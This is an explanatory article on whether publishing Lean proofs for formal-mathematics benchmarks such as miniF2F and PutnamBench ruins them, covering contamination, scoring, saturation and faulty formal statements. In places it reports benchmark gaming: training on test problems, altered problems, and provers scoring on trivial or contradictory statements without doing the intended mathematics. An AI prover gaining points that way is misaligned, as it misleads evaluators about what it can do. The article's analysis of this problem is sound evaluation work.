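# Does publishing the solutions to a benchmark make it lose its value? The arguments and the evidence from formal mathematics

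## What are a formal proof, a published solution and a saturated benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. In formal mathematics, the problems are theorems. An AI system writes a proof in a programming language, and a computer checks every step. The people who build these benchmarks disagree about whether to publish the proofs. Some withhold them because they expect published proofs to enter the training data of later systems and raise scores to the maximum. Others want to publish them so that readers can catch errors and researchers can learn from them.

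### Why test problems stay apart from training data

Benchmarking took its present shape in the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had funded years of grand promises about machine translation and vision and needed a way to judge progress. DARPA had researchers build models from public data, then scored the models on unseen data. The method has barely changed since. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes it as splitting the data in two, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the models on the test set.

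The split matters because a score is usually meant to estimate the probability that a system could prove a new theorem of the same kind. Suppose a test has n theorems, and let cᵢ be 1 if the system proves theorem i and 0 if it doesn't. The score is s = (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for reading s as an estimate of that probability. The test problems have to be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They have to be independent draws from a single population of problems. There also have to be enough of them. With 244 problems and a score near 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of about three percentage points.

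Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data, violates the first condition. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files; they pick up blog posts and solution write-ups about it; developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a chosen set of examples) on questions that resemble the benchmark's; or developers deliberately add the test items to the training data. Image-recognition researchers in the 2010s trained on known datasets, but language models train on huge crawls of the web, so an outsider testing one doesn't know which texts it was trained on.

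Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce text because it trained on that text. It is a property of the model, whereas contamination is a property of the data. Even memorised answers may not raise a score. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) cites experiments by Magar and Schwartz in which the effect on scores depended on the model's size, the learning rate and the position of the leaked examples in the training data. The survey also distinguishes leaks of questions alone from leaks of questions with their answers, a difference that is large for theorems.

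The strictest protection is a held-out set, meaning test problems that developers never receive, but few benchmarks have one. Statisticians advised locking test sets in a vault, according to the Max Planck article, but machine learning researchers posted them on the internet.

### What Lean checks in a small theorem

The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer does the checking. The most popular language for this among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Theorems and proofs in Lean are written as code. Lean users share a library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that they can cite in any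 new proof. An informal proof is the ordinary kind, written in mathematical prose.

Take the claim that if a² + b² = 2, then ab ≤ 1. An informal proof fits on a line or two. The square (a − b)² is never negative, so 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2, and halving both sides gives ab ≤ 1. In the current version of Lean the theorem and a proof look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem ab_le_one (a b : ℝ) (h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
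  nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

Everything from "theorem" up to the sign := is the formal statement. It declares two real numbers a and b, gives the name h to the hypothesis that their squares add up to 2, and states the conclusion. The last line is the formal proof. It calls nlinarith, a tactic, which is a small program that searches for one kind of proof. Here it combines known inequalities until the conclusion follows. The brackets contain three hints, each the fact that some square is not negative, but only the hint about a − b is necessary.

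An early prover (an AI system that writes formal proofs) produced this line, including the superfluous hints, in 2021. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked in the online thread *MiniF2F* whether it had really done so without human help. Stanislas Polu (2021) replied that it had, apart from its training on Mathlib.

When someone runs the file, Lean works out the statement in terms of Mathlib's definitions. The nlinarith tactic then builds a long, explicit proof, and a core program called the kernel checks it step by step, so an accidental bug in the tactic can't make Lean accept a false theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a further check, a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Lean has three standard axioms. If the list includes sorryAx, the proof has a gap, because Lean users write "sorry" where a proof is missing. Replacing the last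 line above with "sorry" gives a benchmark problem as a prover receives it.

None of this shows that the formal statement matches the original problem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, gives a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement compiles in Lean. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. A formal statement that is weaker than the original problem is harder to notice, because a prover can prove it and every automatic check passes.

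The same division of labour holds for very large proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib; dozens of people compiled the code; two tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was exactly Mathlib's; and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Software did nearly all of this work, but vetting the statement took people who know both Lean and number theory. Without such people, readers can misunderstand what a piece of Lean code proves. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did).

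### Four things that a benchmark maker can publish

miniF2F, which Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) introduced in *MiniF2F*, contains 488 formal statements from school and undergraduate mathematics and from competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Half of them are for validation, meaning use during development, and half for the final test, and both halves are public. PutnamBench, from Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, draws on the Putnam competition, the leading mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. It had 640 problems at release and now has 672 in Lean.

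"Solution" is ambiguous for problems like these. A 2008 Putnam problem asks for all continuously differentiable functions f such that, for every rational number q, f(q) is rational and has the same denominator as q. The final answer is the set of functions f(x) = x + n and f(x) = −x + n, for every integer n. The informal proof is the prose argument that these functions work and no others do. The formal statement is the Lean code that poses the problem, and the formal proof is Lean code that the kernel accepts. Any of these four can be public without the others.

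| | miniF2F (2021) | PutnamBench (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | public | public |
| Final answer | inside the formal statement | public, separate from the formal statement |
| Informal proof | public elsewhere; a later version includes them | public elsewhere |
| Formal proof | public for some problems | withheld |

How much each of these gives away depends on the scoring rule. The project website *PutnamBench* points out that MATH and GSM8K, two collections of problems in plain English, award the point for the right final number, so a model that has seen the leaked answers can score without solving the problems. In Lean, the number earns nothing without a proof, though finding it can still be most of the difficulty. Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Tsoukalas and colleagues keep the answer outside the formal statement so that a prover can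 try to find it first.

Informal proofs of Olympiad and Putnam problems are generally available in books and on forums, whether or not a benchmark maker publishes them. A later version of miniF2F, described on Reservoir's page *lean dojo mew*, includes one with every problem. Polu conceded in the 2021 thread that the web text used to train the early prover might include informal proofs of miniF2F problems, though no Lean code. Polu doubted that this mattered, because the team's models did about as well on competition problems from 2021, which were newer than the training data. This evidence is sensible but thin, since Polu gave no figures.

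Tsoukalas and colleagues call this route indirect contamination. In 2024 they were somewhat reassured by how badly AI systems wrote formal proofs, but that reason has mostly gone. Hales describes autoformalization, in which AI translates prose mathematics into formal code, as a practical reality in 2026. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Publishing an informal proof is now much closer to publishing a formal one than it was when PutnamBench appeared.

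The formal proof remains the one item that a system could copy out for full marks, and even then the copy has to compile. The 2021 proof of ab ≤ 1 was in Lean 3, and Lean 4 rejects the original file. Tsoukalas and colleagues left formal proofs out of PutnamBench altogether, and when they searched public repositories for proofs of Putnam problems they found none. (There is at least one now. Their own website prints a full Lean proof, by GPT-4o, of a problem from 1988.)

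A complete benchmark includes both informal and formal versions of its statements and proofs. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and informal statements disagreed for more than half of the problems in miniF2F, and then released a complete version of the benchmark in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*.

### Counting attempts

Provers usually get more than one try. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a system solves when it has k attempts at each:

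- Ten problems, one attempt at each, four solved: pass@1 is 40%.
- Ten problems, eight attempts at each, six solved at least once: pass@8 is 60%.

The measure suits formal mathematics because Lean identifies any successful attempt, so nobody has to grade the failures, but it also makes scores easy to misread. A prover with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of solving it within 32 attempts (1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97). Real attempts are far from independent. Zheng and colleagues' prover, GPT-f, solved 24.6% of miniF2F's test problems with one attempt at each and only 29.2% with eight, which suggests that most problems were either solvable on the first attempt or well beyond its ability. Either way, pass@1 and pass@32 scores shouldn't be ranked together.

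### Measuring, ranking and diagnosing

Researchers use a benchmark to measure what a system can do, to rank systems, and to find out where a system goes wrong so that they can improve it. A benchmark can stop working for one of these uses and still work for the others, and much of the argument about publishing solutions depends on which use people have in mind.

Measurement is the most fragile use of a benchmark. A score of 60% is supposed to mean that a model would solve about 60% of new problems of the same kind. It does not mean that if the benchmark is contaminated, or if its formal statements are easier than the problems they represent. The Max Planck article adds that accuracy figures often fail to replicate even between similar datasets.

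Rankings are more stable than scores. In image recognition, the order of the leading models stayed much the same across very different datasets, while the scores changed. A ranking can also stay correct after a leak. Suppose system A would solve 60% of the problems unaided and system B 50%. If both train on leaked proofs and each gains 20 points, the scores of 80% and 70% are wrong but the order is right. If only B trains on them, B leads by 70 to 60 and the order is wrong too. One remedy in the Max Planck article is therefore to fine-tune every model on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all of them are equally prepared.

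Diagnosis depends less on the score and more on the quality of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues used miniF2F to diagnose a system that connected an autoformalizer, which turns a prose problem into a Lean statement, to a prover. At best, the system correctly translated and proved about 36% of the problems, although the accuracies reported in the literature, 97% for translation and 69% for proving, would suggest about two thirds. Some translations did not compile, some compiled but posed a different problem, and sometimes the prover found no proof. When the researchers sorted the failures by hand, they also found faults in the benchmark itself. Reference proofs help with this kind of work, but contamination can still undermine it, because a system that reproduces a stored proof shows no weakness on that problem.

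Saturation mainly means that a benchmark can no longer rank the top models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the top models are bunched together well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits once used to test new techniques, is clearly saturated, since current methods get about 99.87% of the digits right.

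The highest possible score on a benchmark can be below 100%. Ospanov and colleagues found 16 statements in the original miniF2F that no one can prove as written, so a perfect prover would have scored 472 out of 488, or just under 97%. Saturation is not always bad, since Akhtar and colleagues remark that for a sound benchmark it means the task is solved. But a system gets the same leaderboard score whether it worked out the proofs or memorised them.

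## What are the arguments for and against publishing the proofs?

The miniF2F and PutnamBench benchmarks come with opposite instructions about publishing proofs. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu) encourages researchers to contribute the proofs that their systems find, and the benchmark's download page asks for any new proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The page requests proofs for both halves of the benchmark but offers only the validation half for reinforcement learning, in which a prover learns by trial and error from the attempts that Lean accepts.

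These two rules conflict, as one user, Jason Rute, noticed on the day of the release in May 2021. Rute, who had helped to build the datasets behind the Lean version of GPT-f, asked in a *MiniF2F* thread whether theorems from the test half should stay out of Mathlib's archive. Polu replied that anyone who used the benchmark could enforce such a rule afterwards, and suggested tagging copied proofs so that developers could filter them out. This works if a team assembles all of its own training data, but not if it starts from another company's language model, because it can't filter the data that model was trained on.

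When Tsoukalas and colleagues launched PutnamBench in July 2024, they instead tried to limit leakage by leaving out the proofs, though they said they were open to other views. In the instructions that accompany the files, they also ask users not to write formal proofs of the problems at all, and not to post proofs in public as evidence for a place on the leaderboard. This is a lot to ask, because writing a proof is the surest way to check whether a formal statement is right.

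Many teams had used miniF2F's validation half for more than evaluation, so Tsoukalas also proposed a compromise for PutnamBench. It would be divided by exam year, with the older problems open to training and the recent ones kept for testing. In January 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues still described such a split on their website only as a possible response to users' feedback.

### The exchange of March 2025

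On 4 March 2025, *A dataset of proofs for 20 IMO problems and extracted lemmas* (Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, 2025) announced complete formal proofs of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), drawn from miniF2F and elsewhere. It also split the proofs into 1,329 lemmas, the smaller theorems used to prove a main result. DeepSeek Prover, the best prover that Yousefzadeh's team tested, proved 39% of the lemmas. Both it and Goedel Prover succeeded only on lemmas with very short proofs, under three lines on average.

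Some of the proofs were less new than Yousefzadeh thought. Joseph Myers, who has written conventions for stating IMO problems in Lean, pointed out that four of the problems already had proofs in Compfiles, a public collection of competition problems. A Lean 3 proof of one of them had been public since July 2022. Yousefzadeh had checked Mathlib's IMO directory and the AI literature but not Compfiles, and promised proofs of four more problems to make up for it. A developer who wanted to exclude every public proof from training would probably have missed some too, since even someone who had just spent months on these problems did.

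The next day Andreas Gittis objected that public solutions to problems in a benchmark's test set could lower the benchmark's value, and that Yousefzadeh could have done the same work on 20 IMO problems outside miniF2F. Myers replied within the hour, saying that all 392 past IMO problems should have public formal statements and proofs. Myers argued that people who use a public benchmark are responsible for excluding related material, formal or informal, from their training data, or else accounting for its influence on the score. Myers also considered it perfectly reasonable for anyone trying to solve future IMO problems to train on past ones, although 392 may be too few to help much.

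Gittis was thinking of miniF2F as a measuring instrument, while Myers was thinking of a library of formal mathematics that would eventually contain a proof of every old competition problem. Gittis's alternative would have delayed the publication of proofs for the miniF2F problems, but if Myers's project succeeds, the library will eventually include them anyway.

The release itself could have raised a prover's score on miniF2F's test half by at most about eight percentage points, even if the prover had memorised a proof of every IMO problem there, because these make up only 20 of the 244 problems. However, they are among the hardest in the set, and they still separate strong provers once the easier problems have been solved.

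### Leaks that nobody can see

Myers's rule depends on users of a benchmark knowing what their models trained on. Four months earlier, Rute (2024) had explained in *Lean benchmarks for modern (opaque) LLMs* why they often don't. The example was ProofNet, a benchmark of theorems from undergraduate mathematics. The developers of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, had removed ProofNet from their training data. But they had built Llemma on Meta's Code Llama, and Rute asked whether Code Llama had trained on ProofNet. Auguste Poiroux, another participant, thought this unlikely because Code Llama's data ended in September 2022, before ProofNet came out, but conceded that nobody outside Meta could be sure the later fine-tuning data didn't include it. Poiroux saw the main problem as opaque language model training, which benchmark makers could do little about.

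Rute therefore assumes that benchmark problems will leak, and wants every benchmark maker to plan for it. Many makers put a canary string, a unique marker, in a benchmark's files so that developers can find and delete them from crawled text. Rute calls canary strings good but probably insufficient. Developers can't use them to find independent proofs of the same theorems. Such proofs keep appearing because people who want AI to do well in future competitions have a reason to formalise problems from past ones. Rute expected the overlap with miniF2F to grow and to reach PutnamBench soon. Rute also wants makers to account for informal proofs already online, since a prover may only have to translate them into formal ones.

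Rute also complains that people game benchmarks, as Goodhart's law predicts when it says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Harmonic, a company that builds provers, had reported 90% on miniF2F. By Rute's account, it changed some of the problems, trained on very similar ones and probably used a lot of computing power on each. DeepSeek was "probably" doing reinforcement learning on the test problems without realising it. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO, took three days of computation, far more than people had in mind when they proposed an IMO challenge for AI. Rute doesn't say that any of this is necessarily wrong, and the two claims qualified by "probably" are informed suspicions rather than findings.

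None of the three cases requires a published proof. In reinforcement learning, a prover writes its own proofs and needs only the formal statements from outside. Myers made this point about AlphaProof in the launch thread of Tsoukalas and colleagues, saying that a collection of statements was enough to learn from, even with some wrong ones included. Withholding PutnamBench's proofs keeps developers from copying somebody else's, but a prover can still train on the public statements until it finds its own proofs.

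Alex Meiburg replied that Rute's criteria conflict. Rute wanted problems that matter to people who work on theorem proving, that nobody plans to formalise, and that have no informal proof online, and Meiburg had trouble imagining one. If Meiburg is right, leakage is almost unavoidable for any benchmark of interesting mathematics. Rute thought a leaked benchmark might still have some value. A model that trained on ProofNet won't necessarily score 100%, but readers will doubt whether its results carry over to new problems.

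### How publication is supposed to ruin a benchmark

The fullest statement of Gittis's worry comes from people who reject it. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, a position paper of July 2025, report that the release of the IMO proofs raised concerns about devaluing miniF2F, and set out the assumptions behind those concerns. With every step spelled out, the argument runs:

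1. The proofs become public.
2. Developers train their models on them.
3. A trained model reproduces them easily.
4. Scores on the benchmark reach the ceiling.
5. Researchers leave for a harder benchmark.

Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that reproducing the proofs isn't easy, and that the best provers still hadn't proved most of the IMO problems in miniF2F after the proofs came out. That result is weak evidence by itself, because a prover can't reproduce proofs it never trained on, and most developers of those provers hadn't said what they trained on.

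In their other reply, Yousefzadeh and Cao expect the machine-learning community to stop hiding training data, and they expect more research with open models and open data. Researchers who work that way would probably keep training and test problems apart, and others could check that they had. The best result of this kind that Yousefzadeh and Cao cite is a score of about 40% on miniF2F from 2022, which was already three years old when they forecast this growth.

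Yousefzadeh and Cao don't object to people who see no need to separate training from test data, as long as those people are open about it. A model that can reproduce every known proof might be useful in practice. Nobody knew the minimum model or training method needed to reproduce complete sets of proofs for miniF2F and PutnamBench, and Yousefzadeh and Cao think finding out would be a sound step towards better provers. This is a fair research question, but a benchmark used this way tests training methods, and its scores don't belong on the same leaderboard as scores on unseen problems.

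### The costs of secrecy

Most of the position paper is about what researchers lose when proofs stay private. Yousefzadeh and Cao want every new benchmark to be complete, with its makers responsible for all the statements and proofs. One reason is that a formal proof shows that a statement is provable. Their other reasons concern who can take part in the research.

Yousefzadeh and Cao imagine a researcher new to the field who downloads Kimina Prover, a free prover, and looks at two problems it fails to solve. The prover writes 3 lines of Lean for a 1985 IMO problem and 44 for an algebra problem. Without finished proofs, the researcher can't tell how close either attempt came. The known proof of the IMO problem has more than 1,200 lines, and that of the algebra problem has about 100. A researcher who knows this can see that the prover hardly began on the IMO problem, and can choose a model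 able to write a proof that long. They think that people who are good at building AI models shouldn't have to learn Lean first. As a comparison, they cite ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and argue that researchers' access to its labels did not harm progress.

This researcher could learn even less from PutnamBench. Kimina Prover had solved 10 of the benchmark's then 657 problems, with 192 attempts at each, and its developers kept the proofs private, as the benchmark's makers had asked. To learn which 10, the researcher would have to run the prover on the whole benchmark, which Yousefzadeh and Cao estimate would take a few graphics processors a couple of weeks. This is a real burden, but the makers could remove most of it and keep their policy by publishing a list of the solved problems, which would reveal no proofs.

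The complaint about duplicated work is harder to answer. Yousefzadeh and Cao estimate that one person who knows Lean could prove every theorem in miniF2F in several months. If the proofs are private, each team that wants them has to repeat that work. The work also earns little credit, because the field rewards record scores and regards proofs written by hand as manual labour, so a team that has written proofs has a reason to keep them private until it has trained a record-breaking model on them. A large company has the resources to write the proofs and train the model, but a small group doesn't, and somebody else may release the same proofs just as the group finishes.

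Published proofs also let outsiders check developers' claims about their systems. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that an IMO proof released with BFS-Prover was incomplete, because it ended in a command that only makes sense while at least two goals are still unproved. They also found that an early DeepSeek-Prover paper had showcased a proof of an Olympiad problem whose formal statement contained a false assumption, from which the prover had derived a contradiction.

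One argument is that benchmark makers hide proofs because model developers hide training data. DeepSeek-Prover v1.5 trained on the validation half of miniF2F. Its developers mention this in one sentence, but they don't say how many proofs they used or release them. Another team then built Goedel Prover on it with more unreleased data and set a new record. Outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from better data or a better method. If developers published their training sets, anyone could check them for test problems, and benchmark makers would have less reason to keep proofs private.

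Yousefzadeh and Cao add that miniF2F became less open when its repository stopped accepting new proofs, which they count as concealment. Neglect is at least as likely an explanation, since the last repository change recorded on the *MiniF2F* page dates from August 2023. Rute blames neglect for miniF2F's uncorrected errors, arguing that a benchmark owned by researchers at a company has nobody to maintain it once they leave.

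The position paper has a weak spot in one of its own examples. Kimina Prover had failed 32 times on a problem from a 1987 American competition. After Yousefzadeh and Cao corrected the informal proof that accompanied it, the prover succeeded on its first attempt. They present this as a benefit of better benchmarks. It also suggests that a good informal proof can do much of a prover's work for it, which is what people who want to withhold solutions are afraid of. (It is one problem, so it doesn't prove much either way.)

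### What evidence could settle

Benchmark makers don't control the decision to publish proofs. Yousefzadeh needed nobody's permission to publish proofs of miniF2F problems, and PutnamBench's rule is only a request. The other claims in the argument are empirical, and some are easier to test than others.

Outsiders can seldom find out whether the developers of closed models train on published proofs. The easiest claim to test is that a model trained on the proofs can then reproduce them easily, since anyone with an open model can fine-tune it on known proofs and count how many it reproduces. Showing that publication pushes scores to the ceiling is harder because scores also rise as provers improve, so it requires a comparison with a benchmark whose proofs stayed private. Later papers show whether researchers have stopped using a benchmark, but researchers also stop using one when AI has solved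 it without relying on published proofs.

Gittis's worry holds even if no model gets near 100%, since remembered proofs distort a score long before then. Five of them in miniF2F's test half account for two percentage points. Yousefzadeh and Cao say that it isn't trivial to make a model reproduce *all* the proofs, which answers the prediction of saturation but doesn't address this smaller, likelier harm. No experiment can decide how to weigh that harm against the help that reference proofs give to people who build provers.

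### Did open training data grow?

Yousefzadeh and Cao's forecast looked reasonable in 2025. In March, Self-Play Theorem Prover led PutnamBench, having solved 8 of 657 problems with 4,096 attempts at each, and its developers had released the model. In Tsoukalas and colleagues' PutnamBench thread, Zheng Yuan named three datasets that anyone could use to train a prover, including one from the same project. The leaderboard had begun to mark entries as fully or partly open-source.

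Since then, developers have made more progress in opening their code than their training data. In January 2026, *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu 2026) presented an open-source system that solved all 12 problems of the latest Putnam exam. But the system works by directing Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, general-purpose models whose developers don't publish their training data. This hardly matters for a new exam, whose problems the models can't have seen, but on a benchmark of old problems, a user of such a system can't follow Myers's rule.

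The best results on PutnamBench raise the same difficulty. Logical Intelligence, a company that develops software-verification tools, paired its prover Aleph with GPT-5.2 and solved 668 of the 672 problems. Xue (2026), in *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos*, listed six organisations known for results on such problems, and all six were companies. This was an offhand list in a forum, not a systematic survey, and some of the results were in prose rather than Lean. Still, the forecast has come true only in part. Researchers have more open code and datasets than in 2022, but the strongest provers depend on models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

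### PutnamBench after the last problem fell

In August 2026 Aleph solved the remaining problems. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the company sent its results for all 672 problems to the PutnamBench team for verification on 25 August. The announcement gives the proofs' length (7 to 7,598 lines, 924 on average) and cost, but it doesn't include the proofs themselves or mention any change in the benchmark's policy. As late as January 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues still stated on their website that no formal proofs exist for any of the problems and that direct contamination is therefore impossible. There is no sign that the team has lifted its request.

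But the reason for the request has changed since 2024, when there were almost no proofs to leak. Now at least one company has a full set, and the policy doesn't stop a company from training its next model on proofs that its last model found. Outsiders lack the proofs, as Yousefzadeh and Cao complained. They can also now estimate what duplicating the work would cost. Logical Intelligence spent about $49,700 on the 672 solutions, and another team that wants a set has to find its own money and its own prover, since Aleph isn't publicly available.

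The proposal that makers should write every proof before they release a benchmark would have meant a huge amount of work for PutnamBench in 2024. Tsoukalas and colleagues needed about 25 minutes to formalise each statement in one language, or some 270 hours for 640 problems. The provers they tried in Lean could prove only one of the 640, so people would have had to write nearly all the proofs by hand. Today a prover can do this work, but if it can write all the proofs for a new benchmark, the benchmark is already too easy for that prover when it is released. Makers who want both complete proofs and problems beyond the best AI systems still need people to do much of the work.

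Newer projects tend to favour publication. The leaderboard of lean-eval, a benchmark of hard formalisation problems on the Lean website, links to public proofs where they exist. About a month after the December 2025 Putnam exam, the company Axiom released its prover's Lean proofs of all 12 problems, as its *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes. Tsoukalas and colleagues have said they will keep adding problems from new exams to PutnamBench. If they add these 12, the benchmark will include problems whose formal proofs were already public.

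## How many errors survive in a benchmark that has no published proofs?

Lean compiles false statements as readily as true ones, as the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem showed, so someone who writes a statement without proving it gets no warning if it is wrong. Trying to prove the statement is a good test, because the attempt gets stuck if a hypothesis is missing and ends suspiciously early if the statement has become trivial. Yousefzadeh and Cao gave this in their position paper as one reason for wanting every benchmark to come with proofs.

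A faulty statement can lower or raise a score. If the statement is false, even a perfect prover fails. If it is trivially true, or much weaker than the original problem, a prover gets the point without doing the intended mathematics. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five Lean benchmarks, not including PutnamBench. They warn that the two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark. An unremarkable score therefore doesn't mean that the statements are sound.

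### A triangle with no area

Tsoukalas and colleagues cross-checked the formal statements in PutnamBench before releasing it. In the thread announcing the release, a Lean user named Eric Wieser reported that the first problem he opened involved the area of a triangle, for which Mathlib had no ready theorem. The formal statement defined the area as the volume of the triangle's convex hull, the set of all points on or inside it. This works in the plane, where "volume" in Lean means area, but the problem was set in three-dimensional space, where a flat triangle has zero volume. Wieser realised a day later that the statement made every area zero.

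The triangle with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) has area √2/2, or about 0.71, but under this definition its area is 0. A theorem that the area is √2/2 would therefore be false, while a theorem that two such triangles have equal areas would reduce to 0 = 0, which any prover could prove.

Wieser had suggested a different definition, the two-dimensional Hausdorff measure, which assigns areas to surfaces in space. Three weeks later Myers explained that this would also be wrong. The statement represented points as plain triples of real numbers, and Lean takes the distance between two such triples to be the largest difference between their coordinates, not the straight-line distance. With that distance, the example triangle has an area of 0.5. Even with ordinary distances, the measure would need rescaling. Myers concluded that it is hard to be confident in a formal statement without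 formalising a solution.

Other readers of the thread found errors faster. Within half an hour of the announcement, David Renshaw noticed a problem with the 2008 question about functions that preserve denominators, which the makers had printed in their paper. They had entered the conditions on the function as default values, which anyone who applies the theorem can override, so Renshaw suspected that the theorem didn't mean what they intended. Ten minutes later, Adam Topaz found the same mistake in a problem from 1988. Wieser then traced nonsensical extra variables in a handful of statements to a default Lean setting that treats an undeclared name as a new variable instead of reporting an error.

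All of these people found the errors by reading the statements, without proving anything.

### A word that repeats after zero letters

An error in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, instead made a problem trivial to prove. The problem concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for a positive integer n. To express "minimal", the formal statement included the hypothesis that no natural number smaller than N is a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

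Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a machine-written proof that does this, deriving the contradiction in a few lines without using the combinatorics. Lean was right to accept it, and it would have counted as a success on the leaderboard. CombiBench has since corrected the statement by adding the one missing condition, that the smaller period be positive.

Most weakened statements are less extreme. A 1983 IMO problem has two parts: proving an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determining when equality holds. miniF2F kept only the first part. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the second, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B failed to prove the full statement, though it had proved the shorter version.

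### Counting the errors in miniF2F

In November 2024 Rute estimated that 10 to 20% of the Lean code in benchmarks without proofs contains mistakes that make a problem trivially true or trivially false, and gave miniF2F, PutnamBench and ProofNet as examples. For miniF2F, that would mean 49 to 98 faulty statements out of 488. The estimate was an expert's guess in a forum post, not a count, but others have since counted some of the errors.

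False statements in miniF2F turned up slowly. In April 2025, almost four years after the benchmark appeared, Kimina Prover's developers reported that they had repaired five unprovable theorems. In a full review later that year, Ospanov and colleagues counted 16 unprovable statements, 13 of them in the test half.

One of the 16 statements looks harmless. Let r be a real number whose cube root and the reciprocal of that cube root add up to 3. The problem is to show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. miniF2F wrote the cube root as r to the power 1/3, but Mathlib defines this power through complex numbers, which for a negative r gives half the cube root of −r. The condition therefore also holds at r ≈ −143.6, where r³ + 1/r³ is about minus three million. Ospanov and colleagues formally proved that the original statement fails for a negative r. After they corrected it, Kimina Prover proved the new version.

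Weakened statements were far more common. Ospanov and colleagues classed 88 as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified, because their goals had changed significantly. Counting only the 16 unprovable statements as mistakes gives a rate of about 3%, well below Rute's range. Adding the 81 raises it to about 20%, at the top of the range, although few of those 81 were trivial in the strict sense. In all, about 40% of the formal statements contained some error. Errors in the informal versions help to explain why the formal and informal versions disagreed for more than half of the problems.

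The corrections made the benchmark harder for provers that started from the formal statements, but had the opposite effect on a second kind of test. Goedel-V2, the strongest prover in the study, fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on the test half, even though it could now prove eight of the 13 formerly impossible problems. Before the corrections, overly easy statements had raised its score more than false ones had lowered it.

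The other test combined an autoformalizer with a prover and counted only proofs of the original problem. Here Ospanov and colleagues report a rise from 40% to 70%. However, the two figures belong to different provers. Goedel-V2 rose from 49.2% to 69.7%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B from 40.2% to 60.2%, so the gain for a given prover was about 20 points. (The earlier figure of 36% is close to the score of an older model, Kimina Prover.)

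On the original benchmark, Lean accepted proofs from the combination with Goedel-V2 for 77.5% of the problems, but the combination proved the real problem in only 49.2% of all cases. After the corrections, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. Errors in the benchmark had therefore caused most of the 28-point gap between what Lean accepted and what deserved credit. Some of the improvement came from adding the answer to informal problems that had left it out, which made them easier to translate. On a stricter version, which restores the competition wording, Goedel-V2 reached 61.5%.

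### Counting the errors in PutnamBench

PutnamBench had no comparable review, so most of what is known about its errors comes from people who tried to solve it. By March 2025, Tsoukalas and colleagues had thanked eight outside contributors for new problems and repairs but had not said how many statements had changed. The best count comes from Aleph's runs on the benchmark, from which Logical Intelligence reported 15 corrected statements in December 2025 and 12 more in January 2026. By August the total was 28, and Logical Intelligence says that all the corrections were accepted into PutnamBench.

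The benchmark's repository records at least 15 corrections of this kind. A contributor called logical-ivan submitted them with a reason for each, and Tsoukalas merged them on 30 December 2025. A careful reader could have caught several of the errors. One statement required three integers all to be zero, whereas the problem requires that they not all be zero. Another risked dividing m by n as natural numbers, which would turn 3/4 into 0. The answer recorded for a 2022 problem was 2e^(−1/2) − 3, which is negative, although the problem is about the average of a sum that can't be negative. The correct answer is 2e^(1/2) − 3, or about 0.3.

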